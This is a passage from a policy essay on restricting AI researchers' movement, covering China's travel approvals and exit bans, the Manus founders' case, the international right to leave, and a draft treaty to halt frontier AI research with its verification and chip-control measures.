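Three of these four restrictions depend on the technology or the project, so they still apply to an engineer who joins a tiny start-up. Once Liang was free to work at Samsung, none of the four would have stopped him from advising it on which experiments to run.

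The lists also suggest how a law could cover secret AI methods without revealing them. Taiwan lists chipmaking by its result, 14 nanometres or better, without describing how to achieve it. A government could likewise list "unpublished methods used to train models above 10^26 FLOP." That wording would cover nearly everything a frontier laboratory knows about training, so the government would need a procedure for lifting the restriction on methods that had become harmless or common. A three-year limit like Taiwan's would probably be too long for most methods. At the pace of improvement in the RAND study, a three-year-old method would need more than twenty times as much computing as the newest one.

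Both secrecy laws, like non-competes, leave it mainly to the company to decide what to allow, so Samsung or TSMC could license a method to a careless domestic firm. An AI safety rule would have to require the regulator's consent as well as the company's.

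## China's travel approvals and exit bans for AI researchers

According to press reports, China requires some of its leading AI researchers to get permission before any trip abroad, whereas Taiwan requires some engineers to get permission before they visit China. Chinese officials reportedly choose people partly for their importance to the country, so the requirement would probably stay with a researcher who left Alibaba for a start-up. The government has not published the requirement, and outsiders know about it only from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. A separate, published power to ban people from leaving the country took effect in September 2026.

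### From advice to approval

In early March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no official ban. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, or that the United States would detain them for leverage in negotiations. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request, after which she could not go home for nearly three years. Reuters' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025) adds that the founder of a major AI start-up cancelled an American trip in 2024 on instructions from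 Beijing.

Later that month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not travel without approval (NDTV, *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*). Nobody has confirmed whether DeepSeek's managers or the government wanted this, or how many people it affected, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time. An employer's hold on a passport should end when the person resigns, so this kind of control, like an entity-based rule, would not follow a researcher to another firm.

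In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to require some AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the version of the story in The Straits Times, China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Some private-sector engineers had already been reporting their travel plans, but they did not always need approval. Officials were now adding people based on how critical they were to the country, not only on their seniority or employer.

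Bloomberg's sources did not describe what happens when a person on the list changes jobs. If people are listed for their own importance, moving to a smaller company would not remove them, and even leaving the field might not do so at once. The sources also could not say how many people are on the list or how senior someone must be to be included. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

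In late September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement now extended to some families. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more. Relatives usually have no secrets to reveal, so the rule is probably meant to give the executives a reason to come home.

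### What the published rules allow

On 31 July 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced new rules on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Most of the 19 articles deal with matters such as false visa applications and travel agents. Article 4 lets officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds. Two of these are a penalty for illegally crossing the border or obtaining travel documents by fraud, and unlawful activity abroad that harms national security. A ban on either of these two grounds lasts between six months and three years.

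The third ground is the relevant one for AI researchers. According to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it applies to a citizen who violates export controls, technology-trade rules or similar regulations in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The commerce ministry or another central department makes the decision. Article 4 sets a maximum length for bans on the other two grounds but not for this one.

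Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stresses that officials must find a violation and may not stop someone only because of their occupation or employer. It adds that a 2012 law already let central departments bar anyone from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or interests. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) says the rules expand the circumstances in which China can stop its citizens from leaving. Japan's trade-control centre, CISTEC, reads the new article more broadly still, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on security grounds even without a breach of a specific law such as export control. The translated text supports Song and Guan's view that officials must find a violation, although the 2012 law would allow the bans CISTEC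 describes.

Song and Guan also say the rules create no general requirement to get approval before leaving. The travel approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore have some other basis, perhaps the 2012 law or informal pressure on companies, but no official has said which.

Officials who impose a ban must tell the person in writing why and how to challenge it, but they can withhold this information if disclosing it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI researcher's case could easily fall under that exception. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how China used the power (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

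| Measure | How outsiders know of it | Who it covers | Likely effect of changing employer within China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against US travel, 2025 | Unnamed sources | Leading AI founders and researchers | None |
| Passports held by DeepSeek's parent, 2025 | Unnamed sources | Key research staff | The control should end |
| Approval before travel, 2026 | Unnamed sources | People judged important, and some relatives | None |
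| Exit ban under Article 4 | Published rules | Citizens who broke technology-export or similar rules | None |
| Exit ban under the 2012 law | Published law | Anyone whose departure may endanger national security or interests | None |

On 16 October the government proposed an export-control list that would expand what can be enforced under Article 4. The list covers 23 AI technologies, and companies would need a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify if it used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or ranked among the world's best. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the FLOP threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

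The draft covers unpublished training methods as well as weights, unlike the American rule of 2025. If it becomes law, a researcher who explains such a method to a new employer abroad could be exporting it without a licence, and an official could cite that breach to stop her from leaving again after a visit home. Song and Guan already warn companies that a conversation may count as a transfer, and advise a review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. The commerce ministry gave safety reasons for the proposal, including keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 20 November the list was still a proposal, but exporters already had to register deals involving the technologies on it, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten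 Restrictions* (2026).

### Manus

The best-documented exit ban on AI researchers began before any of these rules existed. In March 2025, Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing in 2022, released Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* reports that the company moved its headquarters to Singapore that July. It cut most of its Chinese workforce, kept its core technical staff and closed its service in China, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

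Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. At the time, it was unclear whether Beijing would claim authority over a deal made outside China, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*.

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign-investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which relied on three unnamed people. The founders could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal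 review*.

On 27 April the planning agency publicly announced that China's foreign-investment review office had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the companies to undo it. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data. In July the Financial Times reported that most of Manus's earlier investors and its managers would buy the company back at about the price Meta had paid, and in August it reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* adds that Tencent would become the largest shareholder, with a minority stake.

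By 28 September Xiao was back in Singapore for the launch of Manus 2.0. A source told Lianhe Zaobao that officials had lifted the restrictions on both men. In October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a $4 billion valuation. It kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing.

Manus moved its headquarters and key people abroad and found a foreign owner, as a company might do to escape an entity-based rule. China still had power over the founders once they returned, and it barred them from leaving for at least five months while investors negotiated the terms of the sale back. If the founders had ignored the summons and stayed in Singapore, Beijing would have had to rely on other means, such as pressure on their Chinese investors or on any relatives or property they had in China. Founders who have seen this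 may be less willing to return for a meeting.

The order returned the shares but could not undo everything Meta had gained. Meta had already built Manus into its advertising systems, and Manus engineers had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. For several months Meta's staff could learn how the agent worked. Manus does not own a large model, and the Asia Society researcher Lizzi Lee says its value lies in making existing frontier models more useful at lower cost. The knowledge Meta's staff could gain was therefore different from the training methods that most worry safety regulators.

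China has since found a way to stop such sales without holding the founders in the country. The export registration rule that began on 16 October applies when listed Chinese technology comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk argues that the rule "effectively codifies the Manus case". Moving a company's legal home would no longer take it out of Chinese jurisdiction.

### Did Chinese AI depend on people who had worked abroad?

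The value of keeping researchers at home depends partly on how Chinese companies acquired their skills. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston for the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had studied or worked in China, and more than half had never done so anywhere else. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of them later returned to China.

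DeepSeek therefore built a leading model with a mainly home-trained staff. The study counted each author equally, though, and could not identify whose ideas mattered most. A few people with foreign experience may have contributed far out of proportion to their number, as Liang Mong-song did at SMIC.

Foreign experience is easier to find among the leaders of other Chinese laboratories. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Wu Yonghui left a senior research post at Google to lead ByteDance's basic AI research in 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. These prominent examples are not a representative sample. Chinese researchers also learned a great deal without travelling, because Google researchers published the basic design of today's language models in 2017 and American companies kept publishing many of their methods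 for years afterwards.

Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. China's growing share of the field is therefore more likely to have come from people who trained or stayed in China than from a mass return. Data from MacroPolo, a research group that tracked authors at a major AI conference, are consistent with this. The share of leading researchers working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, and the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 47 percent.

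Stanford's AI Index for 2026 estimated that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone. The figures cover all nationalities, and the fall began long before China's approval rule. American policy probably explains part of the fall. In September 2025, for example, the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas.

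The effect of China's travel controls is hard to measure. If fewer Chinese researchers move to America in 2027, the cause could be the approval requirement, a lack of visas, or less interest in going. Comparing restricted researchers with similar unrestricted ones would help, but the government keeps the list of restricted researchers secret.

### The right to leave

Article 13 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights made the right binding. Under the covenant, a state may restrict the right only by law, and only where necessary for reasons such as national security, public order or the rights of others.

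The Human Rights Committee, the group of independent experts that monitors the covenant, concluded in its General Comment No. 27 of 1999 that a state fails the test of necessity and proportionality if it stops someone from leaving "merely" because that person holds state secrets. A restriction must have clear legal grounds in each case, and the state must choose the least intrusive measure that achieves its aim. The committee also objected to rules that give officials unlimited discretion and criticised states that require travellers to get a supporting statement from an employer or relative.

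The committee's comments are not binding, but courts have reached similar conclusions. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of a man who had worked on rockets and spacecraft for a state corporation. He had signed a secrecy undertaking, and Russia refused him a passport for years after he resigned. The court found that this violated his right to leave. It reasoned that he could have passed on secrets in many ways without going abroad, so keeping him in Russia did little to protect them.

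China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it as a party. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but lawyers would struggle to show that travel approvals for a small group do this. The covenant still applies in Hong Kong, where Britain had extended it before the handover. China's constitution does not include a right to leave the country. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the government's summary of the new rules, describes them as protecting travellers' lawful rights and national security.

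If the covenant is applied anyway, Article 4 would come much closer to meeting it than the approval list would. Article 4 depends on a violation, requires a decision about a named person and normally requires written reasons. Its lack of a time limit and its security exception would still be hard to defend. No published law describes the approval list, and people are reportedly on it because of what they know and could do. Extending it to their families is even harder to justify, because the relatives don't have that knowledge and aren't alleged to have violated anything.

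Most governments that might license AI developers have ratified the covenant, including the United States, Britain and South Korea. They would breach it by copying China's list, at least as the committee reads it. Taiwan, which has adopted the covenant's rights in its own law, requires approval only for trips to one destination and only for a limited time, which is easier to defend.

### Security against cost

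An exit control is a stronger barrier to moving abroad than any of the measures in the earlier cases. A British company can sue a researcher who breaks a non-compete by working in another country, and the United States can prosecute a citizen who returns after helping a Chinese chip plant. China can stop researchers at the airport, before they can share any knowledge in person with a foreign employer. It does not need a foreign court to co-operate, and it can act against a founder whose company no longer has an office in China.

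Exit controls add less security for AI than they would for a secret weapons programme. Many leading Chinese developers publish their model weights and describe much of their method, so a foreign laboratory can learn a lot without hiring anyone. They usually withhold their training data, data preparation methods and training code, but a researcher who stays in China can describe these in a call or an encrypted message, or work remotely for a foreign company. The export rules forbid releasing listed technology in these ways, but border officers cannot enforce them. Exit controls do prevent researchers from spending years working alongside foreign colleagues every day, which is how tacit knowledge usually spreads.

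The approval list does not restrict moves between companies within China, such as when Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in 2025 to lead its AI model team. Officials reportedly compile the list to stop technology from leaving the country, not to keep researchers out of careless companies. China would need a different rule to prevent researchers from leaving a licensed developer for an unlicensed one within the country.

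The drawbacks of the approvals are also mostly unmeasured. The Straits Times suggests that they could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep people, and that engineers who want international careers may choose to leave earlier, but neither prediction has data behind it yet. Earlier departures are plausible because officials can list only people whose importance they have noticed. A doctoral student in Beijing who expects to succeed can still accept a place in Singapore or Zurich, and she may think it safer to leave before she publishes a well-known paper.

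Such departures would probably last, since the Carnegie figures show that most researchers who had settled in America by 2019 were still there six years later. The Michigan studies found that the most valuable inventors were the most likely to escape non-compete clauses by moving to another state. China has stopped people on its list from leaving in this way, but this gives researchers more reason to leave before they are added to it. Tighter American immigration rules have the opposite effect, because they leave young researchers with fewer places to go.

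Returning may become less attractive too. When Wu and Yao moved back to Chinese companies in 2025, the press had reported advice against travel to the United States but no requirement for travel approval at private companies. A researcher considering the same move now has to ask whether she could leave again, and whether her children could study abroad. Anyone who settles abroad and becomes a foreign citizen automatically loses Chinese nationality, according to Song and Guan, so Article 4 would no longer apply to her. She would need a visa or another right to stay in China, and officials could still bar her from leaving if she became a criminal suspect.

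The requirement also affects researchers who do not plan to change jobs. A listed researcher needs the same approval to discuss safety testing at a conference as to attend an interview at OpenAI. If officials often refuse or delay approval, Chinese and foreign specialists will have fewer chances to compare evidence about dangerous models. No public figures show how many applications officials have refused or how long they take to decide.

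A government that accepted the covenant's limits could use a narrower exit ban for a person who had already broken the law on protected methods. It would have to give reasons, allow an appeal to an independent court and set an end date. For most training methods, the ban could end within a year or two, since better methods soon replace them. Such a ban might have delayed Linwei Ding if investigators had found his uploads before he left Google. It would not apply to a researcher who had copied nothing and accepted a job abroad.

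## A draft treaty that restricts AI research whoever does it

A researcher who takes a job abroad without copying any files would break few of today's AI laws. A ban on the research itself would still apply to her in every country that adopted it, whoever employed her. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty with such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

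Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty's costs, but experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their draft is a detailed attempt to write AI rules that follow people as well as companies.

### Limits on training and chips

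The United States and China would lead the treaty organisation, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would run the inspections and keep the rules up to date. The draft limits the total computation used in a training run. The last column of the table gives the time such a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most computing power that anyone could keep in one place outside a monitored site.

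| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques | A week to two years |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned | More than ten weeks |

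The upper limit on training compute is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods keep letting small training runs produce more capable models. People could keep using existing models.

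The chip limit is 16 "H100-equivalents", meaning 16 H100s or other AI chips with the same total capacity. Owners of larger clusters would have to declare them and keep the chips in monitored facilities, but could still use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. A lower limit would leave less computing power in private hands but would be harder for inspectors to enforce.

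### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, close to the rate in the RAND study. After three years at that pace, a model that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need about 4 × 10^22, and 16 H100s could train it in four weeks instead of two years. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

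- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across scattered sites or otherwise evade the limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body would classify restricted research as either "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". The draft doesn't give examples of methods in either class.

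Governments would have to stop prohibited research by anyone in their jurisdiction. They also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. Scher and colleagues made this list long to cover work split between countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second who operates chips in a third.

The ban applies regardless of a developer's spending or revenue. It covers Google, a university department and three people renting a server, so a researcher could not avoid it by moving to a smaller developer.

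### A researcher who leaves

Suppose a researcher worked on training methods at a large developer before the treaty took effect. She resigns and starts a company with five former colleagues. Under Article IX, a national agency would already know who she was, because each government would have to keep in touch with people working near the restricted fields. The agency would tell her what she could not work on and could penalise her if she ignored the restrictions. If she discovered a prohibited method by accident, she could report it through a secure channel.

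American and Chinese officials could also monitor her employment status and interview her about her work, perhaps with an official from her own country present. Both measures would apply to people who had worked on restricted topics in the past, so they would continue after she resigned. The treaty organisation could also place auditors in former AI laboratories, but the auditors would not follow her when she left.

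Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre that paid Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for monitoring employment. The precedent is weak because the centre monitored only the hours it paid for.

Nothing in the draft stops her from emigrating. If she moved to another member country, the same ban would apply. If she moved to a country outside the treaty, it's less clear whether she would still be covered, because Article VIII obliges governments to prevent research within their jurisdiction but doesn't expressly mention citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft follows in several other places, requires members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere in the world. A final treaty could copy that clause, though she might then change her nationality, as Gerald Yin did.

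The treaty would mostly act against her new host country instead. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. They could impose sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort sabotage or attack its AI facilities. A member that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters, but the draft doesn't cover what would happen to the researchers who stayed there.

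The draft does help whistleblowers to move. Members would offer asylum and safe travel documents to people who reported violations, and to their families. Article X forbids retaliation, including "restriction of movement", so an exit ban on a whistleblower would breach the treaty even if the country recognised no general right to leave.

### How inspectors could check

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asked how governments could tell whether others were obeying such a ban. He listed 28 possible measures, from search warrants to automated review of computer code. Some exist already and others need years of development. He ranked them by informal judgement and tested none.

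The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a frontier researcher. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six developers for recent models. Allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists, they estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of an Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher's later study gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

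Governments already license far larger professions, so one could keep track of 5,000 people. But a list drawn from today's companies would omit the doctoral students who will know the best methods in three years. Extending the list to everyone at the conferences would mean monitoring many people who will never work on a frontier model.

Scher expects an agreement to require "high-risk" people, as well as organisations, to declare themselves. Someone could be high-risk because of her expertise or because her lawful work resembled banned work, so changing employers would not end her obligations. She might have to register research plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication and use a work computer with monitoring software that inspectors oversee. In the strictest version, she would work in a secure building without her own phone.

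The precedents for these measures mostly concern workplaces. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can interview staff at the facilities they inspect, and American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Applying similar checks to people who have left a facility would go further.

Scher trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most for finding secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a small team, such as six friends who left a company together, has few potential informants, and its members chose one another. A government laboratory with 300 staff has many more people who might object.

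Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because of the penalties, the stigma and the loss of investment. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, methods that now improve threefold a year would improve by about 12 percent a year at 10 percent of previous effort. They would probably improve faster, since the people who carried on would not be a random sample of researchers. Some would have government backing, and Korean courts have dealt with engineers who took large payments from a Chinese chipmaker despite the risk of prison.

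### How much research fits on eight chips?

Most AI companies need data centres, so a founder's computing needs might reveal her work. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, tested this idea on past research in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used in the experiments that introduced each one.

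He found that about half of the 36 methods would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, half the number that the treaty would leave unmonitored. A limit on total computing set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half. The Transformer, the basic design of today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the methods needed almost no computing in total, although several of those needed many chips at once for short tests.

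The estimate could be too low or too high. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and the earlier research each method built on. But researchers with few chips would probably have used them more carefully or run them for longer. He also left out methods that closed laboratories kept secret, and all later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

His table suggests that the newer methods are harder to develop in private. It gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 methods, and 13 of those 23 fall under the eight-chip limit. It gives no hardware for the eight methods from 2024, but all of them used more total computing than GPT-2 did, and most used at least thirty times as much. Barnett found that the computing used in such experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the typical new method would need about 1,000 H100s,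 which inspectors would be much more likely to notice.

Scher cites the researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who have observed that many ideas that look promising in small experiments fail in larger models. He also cites a 2025 study in which several of the most important methods gave different benefits at different scales. A small group with eight chips could therefore develop a list of candidate ideas without knowing which ones would work at scale. Departing researchers have an advantage because they may remember which ideas their old employer had already tested at scale. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing power holds back their research.

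### Chips as a check on a new developer

Chip controls would be very effective against a team that wanted to train its own frontier model. The hypothetical company that planned a first run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need about a century to finish it on 16 H100s. To finish sooner, it would need more chips, and under the treaty any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors would check the training code and reject techniques that weren't on the approved list. A new method developed secretly on a few chips would be of little use if nobody could apply it on a large monitored cluster without revealing it.

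The controls are much weaker against a team that only wants to do research. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be hard below 100. They allow until the second year to register clusters close to the 16-chip limit.

Chip controls also do little to stop a researcher from passing a method to a government with a secret data centre. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest part of the problem.

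Secret projects would get easier with time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement under such agreements, concludes that as violations need less computing power, finding hidden capacity becomes impractical before the other checks do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers as a game. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat can catch up with the frozen frontier faster and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, co-operation was sustainable for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, along with matched safety research that both sides could verify, extended this to nearly 32 months. These durations depend on the numbers Gan chose, but a licensing law that relied on chip controls to contain unlicensed developers would also get harder to enforce over time.

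### If AI systems do the research

Restrictions on researchers are based on the assumption that AI progress depends on human researchers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research, and that researchers could undermine them by moving to countries that refused to co-operate. According to Scher, secret research now needs both experts and computing power, but would need only computing power if AI systems were capable enough.

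By the companies' own figures, this change seems to have begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. Both companies benefit from appearing to lead, and no outsider has confirmed either company's figures.

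If these systems keep improving, a departing researcher's memory will matter less relative to the model itself. A thief can copy a model exactly but can't do the same with tacit knowledge. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors have no reliable way to confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. Entity-based rules are better suited to the risk of copied models than to the risk of staff leaving with what they know.

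For the next few years, though, automation could make each departing person more important. A researcher who knows which experiments to run could have AI agents write the code and run the experiments, and the agents might replace much of the team she left behind. If open models were good enough, the agents could run on one that anyone can download.

Scher mainly proposes preventing the development or spread of AI systems that can do restricted research. For example, an agreement could limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and ban models that score too highly on tests of research skill. It could also require monitored chips to run only approved models. He points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But nobody can yet determine the full extent of a model's capabilities, and none of these checks would work on chips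 that inspectors hadn't found.

### Objections to the treaty

Critics could say that the boundary of the ban is too vague to enforce fairly. A scientist who improves the training of a medical model may have found a better way to train any model. Scher and colleagues say the technical body would answer questions about particular projects and adjust the categories as the field changed, much as an American agency decides daily what counts as a nuclear secret. That would help careful researchers. But in an emergency the head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately, for up to 30 days without the approval of the two leading governments, so researchers could face prosecution under a rule that had changed the week before.

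The list of approved techniques needs to include only well-known ones, so the law would not risk revealing secret methods by naming them. But every new technique, however harmless, would need permission before anyone used it in a monitored run.

Surveillance is a more serious objection, and Scher himself warns that governments could use the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might control it. They add that governments already run large surveillance programmes, and propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their first point persuades only readers who expect superintelligence soon. The interviews also have a practical weakness, because an official from the researcher's own country may attend to protect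 her. If that government were running the secret project, she could hardly report it in front of him.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea," but argue that without restrictions, better methods would keep advancing AI even if nobody trained larger models. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut computing needs about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A new approach that needed few chips could make the rest of the treaty useless without warning.

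This is a strong argument that a halt of many years would need limits on research, but it doesn't make those limits acceptable in a free society. A US ban on teaching and publishing would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent is the 1979 case in which the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government can treat privately developed ideas as secret from the moment they are created. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, voluntarily agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments, which suggests that scientists sometimes accept limits they have helped to write.

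Researchers could move to states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country through trade, security and access to chips. They admit that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb. They estimate that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their last resort is military force, but the draft directs it at hardware and requires it to be proportionate. It is hard to see how that would apply to a dozen researchers with a few ordinary-looking servers in a foreign capital.

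### What a licensing law could borrow

Most licensing proposals are much less intrusive. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers of the most capable models, and suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy or even develop such models. These duties would fall on the developer, so a regulator might not hear of a team that had resigned until the team applied for its own licence.

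A licensing law could adopt several parts of the treaty without banning any research:

- A licensed developer would tell the regulator when someone who knew its most sensitive methods left, and that person would report new AI jobs for a year or two. South Korea's contracts for chip specialists already include a similar duty to report.
- The regulator would brief departing staff on which methods remained protected and answer later questions in confidence.
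- Protection for whistleblowers would continue after they resigned, and the law would cancel any contract term that stopped them from reporting a danger.
- An unlicensed company that employed people from the regulator's list would have to declare any group of AI chips above a set size and say in general terms what it planned to use them for.
- Small developers would have a secure way to report a dangerous method they had found by accident, without penalty for having found it.

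The clause on chips would do the most to close the gap in coverage, because the regulator would be alerted before a new company trained a large model. But a small start-up might avoid hiring experienced researchers to escape the paperwork. A high enough chip limit would reduce that problem, but the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would be too low, since many ordinary AI start-ups use more.

The reporting duty has a different weakness. It would produce a list of names that recruiters and spies would want to see. The regulator could reduce this risk by asking each developer to keep its own list and hand over a name only when that person leaves.
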